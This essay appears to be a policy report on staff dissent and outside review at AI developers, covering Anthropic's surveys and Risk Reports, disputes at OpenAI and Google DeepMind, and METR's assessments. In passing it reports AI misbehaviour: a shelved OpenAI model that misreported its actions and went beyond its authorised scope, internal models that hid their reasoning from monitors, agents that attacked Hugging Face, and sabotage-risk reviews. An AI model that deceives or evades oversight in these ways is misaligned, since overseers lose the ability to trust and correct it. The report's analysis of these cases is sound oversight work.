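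Anthropic still used the survey to support its new conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued that a model unable to easily replace entry-level researchers posed very little risk of automating any kind of research, and it relied mainly on the 16 staff surveyed as evidence that its model could not easily replace them. The five original answers appear in the system card's detailed results, but the card's summary reports a zero, and the executive summary of the Risk Report does not mention the survey.

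The new threshold also makes staff surveys less useful. A researcher can judge from daily experience whether a model could do a junior colleague's work, but very few people can judge the pace of AI progress that way. The five who said yes in February were not necessarily right about Opus 4.6, but their answers look less odd since Anthropic determined in November that the new threshold had been met.

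### Internal reviews that Anthropic published

Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team whose job includes criticising the company's own safety arguments. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader pointed to an internal review mandate in an updated version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. For both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the evaluators wrote a report on the model's capabilities, the stress-testers criticised it, and both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. Anthropic described this process in the two system cards but did not disclose the contents of the critiques.

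Anthropic disclosed much more in October 2025, when it published a pilot report on sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by METR and one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of its stress-testing team.

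Both reviews agreed with the assessed level of risk but raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but did not accept every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but decided to publish without waiting for a consensus. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of the report team later said that the internal reviewers had checked the facts and done a lot of their own analysis, and that they accepted the conclusion but disagreed with some of the framing.

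The reviewers' criticism had an effect. According to Bowman and colleagues, drafting the report and working with both review teams led to substantial revisions to their account of how sabotage might happen, and to changes in how Anthropic trained models, partly to make a model's written reasoning a more faithful guide to its behaviour. Anthropic (2025) explained in the report that its edits after the main draft went out for review were meant to clarify the existing situation, not to add safeguards. The announcement mentions no change to the risk rating.

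This is the closest Anthropic has come, in these documents, to publishing dissent with reasons, but it is not quite dissent because Ziegler and Hubinger agreed with the assessment they were criticising. The company had also asked them to find weaknesses in the argument, so they took less risk than a biologist would by publicly rejecting her company's conclusion.

Little depended on the 2025 report either, which Anthropic described as an early pilot, because the company had already determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold. The public could read the stress-testing team's criticism of the pilot, but not the team's separate document on the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out that threshold. Anthropic gave that document to METR but left it out of the published report.

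Anthropic also gave METR a draft of the stress-testers' review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, along with five passages it had removed from the public version. It answered more than two dozen questions from METR as well (METR, 2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic has published the final internal review, but METR published its own disagreements with the report.

The 2025 report also shows how hard it can be to distinguish uncertainty from disagreement among staff. Anthropic explained that it did not understand the possible routes to sabotage well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability. This could mean that its staff all had similar, vague estimates, or that some thought the risk was many times higher than others did.

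### Where only the conclusion appears

Anthropic often acknowledges uncertainty in its system cards and Risk Reports without saying who was uncertain or why. The February Risk Report rated the danger from new biological and chemical weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk in its executive summary as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Neither summary shows whether staff disagreed.

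The contrast is sharpest in biology, the three reviewers' own field. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to test whether Opus 4.6 could help with biological weapons, and reported that they "generally agreed" that the model made research faster and broader but could not consistently produce new ideas. "Generally" implies that at least one expert may have disagreed, but Anthropic gave no count. For AI research, it published every answer from 16 people.

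Biologists could easily disagree about a judgement in another passage. In one study, experts with doctorates used the model to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical mistakes out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 mistakes as an important sign of growing ability. After further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of turning instructions into laboratory work.

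The change did not affect the assessment of Opus 4.6, because the experts who used it averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, which is above both thresholds. But a later model whose users averaged three mistakes would have raised concern under the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic disclosed both thresholds and the reason for the change, but not whether any of the experts it consulted thought the original threshold was safer.

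OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to compare. OpenAI first thought that Astra might be Critical and later concluded that it was, but everyone could have agreed throughout. Neither company has to publish a split, but Anthropic did not have to publish its split of 11, 3 and 2 either. The frameworks are therefore a poor guide to what a company voluntarily puts in a system card, and Anthropic's example does not prove that its rivals disclose less.

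### Whether companies should publish a split

The surveys are a good case for publishing splits. If readers know only that Anthropic ruled out a threshold, they might assume that the evidence was clear. The original answers let them see that the question was close enough for informed people to disagree, and that the survey had flaws. Anthropic could use readers' criticism to improve the next survey, for example by following up with everyone.

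If companies regularly published staff views, readers could also see whether opinion was shifting before a company changed its determination. The company would need to ask similar people the same question each time, which Anthropic did not do for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Reasons are even more useful, because outsiders can check them against later events. If the three reviewers published their prediction about patient novices, outsiders could see whether users later found that asking again worked, and so whether to take the three or the nine more seriously next time.

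The main objection to disclosure is that staff may be less candid if they expect the public to read their answers. Even publishing only a count could help colleagues or a reporter identify the three respondents, so people might give the answer that causes the least trouble. This concern is serious, but it also applies to the current arrangement. Whoever contacted Anthropic's respondents could already identify them, and an employee is more likely to fear her manager than a stranger reading a system card.

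Reporting a split can also mislead readers. If the five had misread the question, it would have been wrong to report that a third of Anthropic's researchers expected a model to replace their junior colleagues. Publishing only the corrected number avoids that error but hides the correction. Anthropic did better in the detailed results, where it gave both numbers and described what happened in between.

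Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold dissenters' arguments than to withhold their number. To explain their view fully, the three would have to describe which of the model's mistakes a novice could recover from, and how, which could help someone trying to build a weapon. Publishing that three of twelve specialists disagreed would not disclose any of those details. The company could also publish the general argument and remove the laboratory details. Anthropic used a similar approach for the 2025 sabotage report. It gave the full text to its technical staff, the stress-testers and METR, and asked both review teams to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

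Companies might also respond to pressure for disclosure by asking their staff fewer questions. A published disagreement could become evidence in a lawsuit after an accident, so a cautious lawyer might advise against holding a vote that could reveal one. Anthropic could have avoided the criticism of its survey by not running it, or by reporting only that it had consulted its staff.

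## Documented disagreements and what became of them

Anthropic published the survey showing that five of its researchers at first disagreed with their colleagues about Claude Opus 4.6. Most other known disputes inside AI developers became public because somebody resigned, sued or spoke to a journalist. None of the best-known cases closely resembles that of the three reviewers, in which specialists see the same test results and disagree about a threshold. A few concern a particular model, usually whether the company tested it for long enough or got the right approval. More concern the direction of the company or the whole industry.

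### Disputes over particular models

Microsoft and OpenAI used to share a Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes the board, whose procedures dated from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later deployed in other products.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, the former OpenAI researcher who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, said the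 incident was "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had. The tests are therefore well established, although the confirmation as reported does not mention the joint board. The evidence about who at OpenAI knew of them is weaker. Madhyamam also reported that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, so it is unclear who had advised against the tests and whether Altman knew enough to mention them.

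An employee who knew about the test could have made an unusually simple noncompliance report, because it would have depended on whether the joint board had approved the test, without anyone having to judge how dangerous GPT-4 was. Even so, a director learned of the test only in conversation, and neither company appears to have announced any change as a result.

A dispute at OpenAI in May 2024 concerned the time allowed for safety testing. The company gave its safety team one week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Three unnamed people told the Post that members of the team felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet leadership's launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party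 before the tests began.

OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its safety team but insisted that it had not cut corners, Windows Central reported. The company also said that top executives fully supported its Preparedness team, which ran the tests, according to the Sun Journal. The two sides seem to disagree less about the timetable than about whether a week was enough. A week may well be enough for automated tests, but it is too short for the laboratory study that the three reviewers would want. Once leadership has fixed a launch date, requesting such a study means requesting a delay.

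It is unclear whether any of the testers objected through a formal channel or only complained afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month.

Fortune (2024) gave a similar account of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It reported, from unnamed sources, that many staff thought o1 was not ready and that Altman pushed to launch it anyway to improve the company's reputation. The sources also described friction between commercial teams and the teams responsible for preventing risks such as help with biological weapons. But "not ready" can mean unreliable or unfinished as well as unsafe, so the dispute may have been partly about product quality. OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee reviewed o1's evaluation results. If so, some directors reviewed them during the dispute or shortly afterwards, but it isn't known whether anyone told them that staff disagreed about the launch.

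OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model, but it involved no documented dissent. OpenAI disclosed the decision in late September 2026, ahead of a release planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and communicating with users.

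Researchers had flagged the behaviour during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This was an adverse finding rather than dissent, because reporting bad test results is part of the researchers' job. Staff would have been dissenting if they had objected to leadership judging the model safe, or if they had thought the model should have launched. Either may have happened, but nothing public suggests it.

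OpenAI abandoned the launch shortly before its developer conference, so it was willing to act on bad results at some commercial cost. The three reviewers have a harder task because their colleagues do not agree that the results are bad.

More recent reports describe disagreement about models that no company has yet decided to release. In November 2026, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worried that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that some researchers thought the companies might have to restrict access to such models, while others questioned whether to train more capable ones before safety methods improved. Axios's sources also said that some internal models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading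 explanations to the people monitoring them.

Employees also accused management of putting the technology race above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. This evidence again comes from unnamed sources. The reports describe discussions inside the companies, and the timing is promising because employees are raising their concerns while the companies can still act on them. If either company later withholds one of these models, outsiders may never learn whether staff objections contributed.

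### Disagreement with a company's direction

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both resigned in May 2024. The team worked on preventing catastrophe from AI systems far more capable than today's. Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had voted as a director to remove Altman in November 2023, then quickly changed his mind. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure the day after it launched GPT-4o.

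Leike explained his reasons in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. He also thought that safety had become less important to the company than new products. Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

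Leike's posts are good evidence that the disagreement existed, because Leike, a senior employee, described it himself and the chief executive partly agreed. They reveal little about OpenAI's procedures, though. Leike evidently argued with leadership before he left, but the posts do not trace a particular objection from one recipient to the next. He was also objecting to many decisions about money, staff and computing power over a long period, and a channel that handles one complaint at a time would be poorly suited to such a broad objection.

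OpenAI then moved the Superalignment team's work to other parts of the company, which was not what Leike wanted. It also announced the Safety and Security Committee that month. Leike's resignation may have encouraged OpenAI to create the committee, but the company was also facing several other controversies, including one over its exit agreements.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, adopted in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Staff had an obvious reason to debate the change, since some had presumably joined partly because of that pledge. However, there appears to be no public record of a formal staff objection, or of how Anthropic responded to any it received.

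Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported on 16 February that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit in the previous week. Anthropic published version 3.0 later that month, so the resignations were not a reaction to the published text. The Anthropic researchers might have seen a draft, but connecting the two events would require a statement from one of them.

Staff who learned of the change before it took effect could have cited version 2.2, which promised ways to raise any issue with the policy, but version 3.0 removed that promise too.

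### Jacob Coxon and the calls to slow down

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention than the earlier disputes. Coxon had spent about three years working on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Neither company immediately replied to the AP's request for comment.

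Coxon worried that pressure to race would later force Anthropic to cut corners, but he did not accuse it of breaking a rule or misjudging a model. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value. But he had worked there for only four months, so he had little time to see how Anthropic handled internal objections.

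He does not appear to have described raising the matter through a formal channel first, and it is hard to see how one could have helped him. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he believed that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments intervened or all the developers slowed down together. Neither an investigator at Anthropic nor its chief executive could have ordered either.

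Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was one of the two internal reviewers of its 2025 sabotage report, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct while still working at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Hubinger spoke on the record and without prompting. The Associated Press counted two current Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon.

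Hubinger's statement is compatible with Anthropic's published risk assessments, because those mostly concern the company's current models and he was writing about systems it might build over the next ten years. He could agree with every determination Anthropic has made and still think it is on course to build dangerous systems. The three reviewers, by contrast, might be optimistic about AI in general but think the company misjudged this particular model.

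The public reaction to Coxon's resignation was rapid. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and that the chief executives of frontier developers called for a slowdown within days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported the idea before Coxon resigned, so the reaction does not show that the resignation achieved more than any internal channel could have.

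Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement. It argued that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with emerging risks, and warned that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. Other signatories included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, according to Insider.gr.

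Staff at several developers also signed the statement, but it is only partly a case of dissent. An employee who signs alongside her chief executive is not contradicting him, though she may still be objecting to the company's conduct, since it continues to train new models while its leaders say that the industry might need to slow down. The statement is strong evidence of what its signatories were willing to say in public, but it contains no decision for anyone to reconsider and does not require any company to reply.

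The disclosures about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face also came between July and September, and Coxon found METR's report on the attack alarming. His resignation probably made it easier for the chief executives to call for a slower pace, but there is no way to separate its effect from that of the attack or the earlier statement.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company shortly afterwards. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI developers should operate like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Like Coxon's, his published argument is about how the whole industry should work, and he made it after deciding to leave.

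### The researchers OpenAI fired

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, have given a more detailed account of pressing an objection from inside a company. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, describes their objection and the events that led to their dismissal.

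Korbak, Balesni and Wang were concerned about models whose reasoning people cannot read. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read these steps for clues about why a model acted as it did, and OpenAI used them to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In summer 2026, workers at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason longer while writing down less. The three said they had warned OpenAI that such designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control.

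Balesni first shared an outside researcher's proposal against these designs in a workplace chat channel with two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, he and some colleagues had written their own version, which asked companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning from people. Balesni said he discussed it with a senior executive and a member of the board. If his account is accurate, his objection reached people with the power to act on it faster than OpenAI's written procedures would have required.

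Korbak objected to a different decision, arguing internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack properly. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR, so he may have had some influence on the inquiry.

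On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", although he too worried about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to the outside proposal's author. A week later, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang in simultaneous meetings.

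OpenAI denied that it had fired them "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". All three denied leaking anything confidential and said the company never explained in writing what information they had supposedly mishandled. The outside researcher also denied being the source of the leak.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says he thinks the stated reasons for the firings were probably a pretext. He points out that OpenAI fired all three researchers at the same time, yet the reasons they reported were weak and differed from person to person. Wiblin is an advocate who wants staff to put more pressure on these companies, and his argument is inconclusive because a single leak investigation could uncover three separate violations.

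Wang's dismissal is the hardest to explain, because the public has no clear account of what she did wrong. She said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to Wang, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company did not have a problem with the access itself.

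OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the researchers that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, "including from OpenAI". But the company does not appear to have promised to avoid the designs the researchers opposed. In October, the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board, urging it to work with outside safety organisations.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

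The best-documented disputes at Google DeepMind are about military work. In April 2026, about 600 employees signed a petition asking Google's leadership to avoid classified military projects, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon anyway.

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at the company, had tried to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes a lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and a framework he proposed that nobody evaluated. When others did not respond, he apparently messaged the chief executive directly. By his account, senior management had insisted that Google would not give in. He resigned in June. This evidence is detailed and first-hand, but it comes from one side of the dispute.

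Two more researchers left in October. Sofia Liguori objected to Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that current models were "not robust enough" for classified military use, and that Google could not oversee them adequately there. His criticism is closer than the others to dissent from a safety decision, because he disputed whether the safeguards were good enough for a particular deployment. Google may be unable to see how the military uses a model on a classified network, so it would have trouble finding out later whether he was right.

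Google replied that staff have dedicated channels for ethical concerns and that its policies prohibit retaliation. It has also said its agreements include conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but departing staff considered those conditions weaker in practice than the company claimed.

Kirsch also raised a formal concern about his contract. The confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024 prohibited him from ever criticising Google and, he said, made no exception for legally protected disclosures. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he made a formal protected disclosure about the clause in September and said nothing changed. On 21 October he posted the clause on X, and Liguori criticised it in a BBC interview. Dozens of Google DeepMind staff in Britain then joined an internal discussion about it.

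Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" stopped including the lifelong restriction in new employees' contracts. Google did not change existing contracts. It may have started revising its contracts before Kirsch went public, but the timing suggests that the publicity achieved more in two weeks than his formal disclosure had in a month.

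The known dispute at xAI is a lawsuit, reported by Bloomberg in June 2026, in which a former employee alleged that the company had fired him for questioning the safety of its Grok models. The public has only his allegation so far, but a lawsuit can produce better evidence than a resignation because a court can require both sides to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

### Which cases used a formal channel

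A formal channel is a route that the company or the law sets out for raising a concern, such as a hotline, a compliance report or a protected disclosure. The table groups the cases by the route people are known to have used.

| Route | Case | Recipient | What followed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal channel | Kirsch on Google's non-disparagement clause | Google | A partial change, after publicity | Named person, company statements, and a contract reviewed by a newspaper |
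| Informal, inside the company | GPT-4 test in India | An OpenAI director | No known change | Second-hand report; Microsoft confirmed the test |
| Informal, inside the company | Korbak, Balesni and Wang on models with hidden reasoning | Colleagues, an executive and a director | Research leaders agreed in principle; OpenAI fired all three | Named people; OpenAI disputes the link |
| Informal, inside the company | Petition and Turner on military work | Google's leadership | Google signed the deal | First-hand account and press reports |
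| Public statement | Leike on OpenAI's priorities | The public, after arguments with leadership | OpenAI redistributed his team | His own posts and Altman's reply |
| Public statement | Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson on the industry's direction | The public | Leaders called for a slower pace after Coxon's posts | Named people |
| Public statement | "Pacing the Frontier" | Industry, governments and the public | Leaders repeated the call in September | Signed statement |
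| Lawsuit | Former xAI employee on Grok | A court | No known ruling | Untested allegation |
| Unknown | GPT-4o, o1 and the unreleased models of November 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 | Unnamed sources |
| No documented dissent | GPT-6.1 Astra | Not applicable | OpenAI shelved the release | Named executive |

Version 3.0 of the RSP is not in the table because there is no documented staff objection to classify.

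Kirsch's is the only case here in which someone clearly used a formal channel inside the company. The whistleblowers who wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI in 2024 used an external one, and they also complained about contracts. Contract complaints may suit formal channels because a contract can be checked against the law. British law, for example, voids any part of a worker's contract that tries to prevent a protected disclosure. The three reviewers have no such text against which to check a biology determination.

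The table also shows that access to a senior person is not the main obstacle for well-connected staff. Balesni reached a director and Turner had lunch with one of Google's leading scientists, but neither had a right to a reasoned reply. An informal route also depends on whom someone knows, and a junior biologist may not know anyone who can arrange a meeting with a director.

### What the public cases leave out

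Disagreements become public mostly when somebody is still unhappy at the end. When a company settles one to everyone's satisfaction, nobody has a reason to resign or call a journalist, so the public usually hears nothing. These cases therefore don't show that internal channels rarely work.

Suppose one company has 100 serious disagreements in a year and resolves 90 of them well, and staff make five of the other 10 public. A second company has 10 disagreements and resolves none of them well, and staff again make five public. Outsiders would count five failures at each company. They could not tell which company handles disagreement better without knowing how many disagreements each had.

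The bias can also run the other way, because people who lose an argument often stay silent. They may fear for their jobs, hold valuable unvested shares, or believe a contract bars them from speaking. Liguori said that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. A company with a clause like that may have fewer public disputes than Anthropic, where Hubinger could post his estimate of the chance of human extinction and keep his job, at least at the time. Counting public disputes would then make the more restrictive company look more harmonious.

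Companies also choose which successes to reveal. OpenAI explained why it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose planned launch was already news. If the three reviewers had persuaded a chief executive to order a laboratory study that then delayed a model unknown outside the company, the company would have had little reason to announce the delay.

The subject of a dispute also affects how likely it is to become public. Coxon could explain his objection to the industry's direction without revealing test results, and so could the staff who opposed military contracts. The three reviewers would have to discuss confidential evaluations, and perhaps the details of making a pathogen, to persuade anyone that a model had crossed a threshold. Disagreements like theirs are therefore among the least likely to become public, which may be why there is no well-documented example of one ending in a resignation.

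## Outside assessors as a route for staff concerns

If an outside assessor can already see the evidence, staff may not need to resign or leak to be heard outside the company. An assessor could hear the three biologists' argument in an interview or read it in internal messages, check it against the confidential test results, and state publicly that it disagrees with the company. Management could not end the matter by siding with the nine, because the assessor does not work for them.

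METR has already reported the views of Anthropic staff outside the company. For its review of the 2025 sabotage report, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Its autumn 2026 study of AI research at the company covered about 11 weeks of internal data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The study also drew on interviews and informal polls in Slack, the company's workplace chat system. It found that staff using the most capable internal model thought, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

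### External review under the RSP

Section 3.6 of the RSP sets out how outsiders review a Risk Report, a practice Anthropic calls an experiment. A review is mandatory if the LTBT requests one, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research.

A dispute about biology does not trigger a mandatory outside review, but one is required once Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic must then show every section of the report to at least one reviewer, so someone outside the company would read the biology section too. It is unclear whether the company's November determination triggers a review, because it was based on expected progress rather than on a particular model. The trust could remove the doubt by requesting a review. It had not requested one for the August report when Zvi Mowshowitz, in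 *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to do so next time.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have relatives, partners or housemates at the company.

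Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to state publicly whether they disagree with any key claim, and why. They also assess the redactions in the public version, including whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements. They must protect confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

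The main weakness for the three biologists is that the reviewer has a right to the report but not to the internal feedback on it. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions and does not promise interviews with staff. If the drafters rejected the biologists' comments and did not mention them in the text, the reviewer might never learn of them. However, the company has sometimes shared this material voluntarily, and it gave METR an internal review of its February report.

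The review also comes late, after the chief executive has approved the report. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days, so directors could wait 37 days for an outside opinion. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and trust consider the report, which would let directors read an outsider's disagreement alongside the staff's.

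### What METR found in the February report

METR's first review of a full Risk Report covered the section in which Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with this conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field.

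METR mainly criticized the survey of 16 employees. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a researcher who saw a 1% chance that the model could soon replace a junior colleague would have chosen the same answer as one who saw a 45% chance. The survey also introduced a key question by asking about abilities "we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged people to understate what the model could do. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1%.

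METR also disputed the reasoning, arguing that progress could accelerate dangerously even if AI could not replace every researcher, because AI might run all the experiments while people chose the direction. A larger survey about replacing junior staff would not have resolved that disagreement.

The most useful finding for dissenters concerned the five people Anthropic had followed up with about their first answers before it reported a count of zero. One of them never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted the missing reply as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought an accurate summary would give 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who had not directly answered. Anthropic may have understood that person correctly, but readers learned about the missing answer only because an outsider asked for the details.

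Anthropic's response led METR to expect that the company would correct the count, so METR removed its criticism of the count from an updated version of its review. It published the original and updated versions together in May (METR, 2026). METR kept its objections to the survey's design and to the argument about full automation, and both sides still considered the risk very low.

METR did not have everything it needed to investigate the five answers. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the respondents, but it had received only summaries of the conversations with them. An assessor who could speak to the five privately could have asked them whether they had been pressured. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the whole review, though it did not use the veto or redact anything. Such a veto seems to conflict with the freedom to publish that the RSP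 now gives reviewers.

METR also reviewed two sections of the August Risk Report, according to its list of publications. Its November review and companion study led to a sharper public disagreement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic announced its own determination five days after METR's reports. METR may have influenced that determination, but Anthropic had said on the day the reports were published that it was preparing an analysis of where it stood against the RSP.

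Anthropic's redactions weakened METR's public case. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that it had "redacted a lot," making METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to take some of an outside assessor's evidence on trust too.

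### Assessors who work inside Anthropic

Embedded assessors work inside a developer for an outside organisation, so staff can talk to them without waiting for a periodic report. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's rule that employees can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. They cannot share customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company is encouraging staff to share information with the researchers.

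Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted information. These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and a source said Anthropic had recently become more open.

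A separate assessor, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

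### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessor needs. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz reproduces much of the announcements' detail.

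Apollo has placed six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether difficult tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, and can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have not yet agreed the scope of a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

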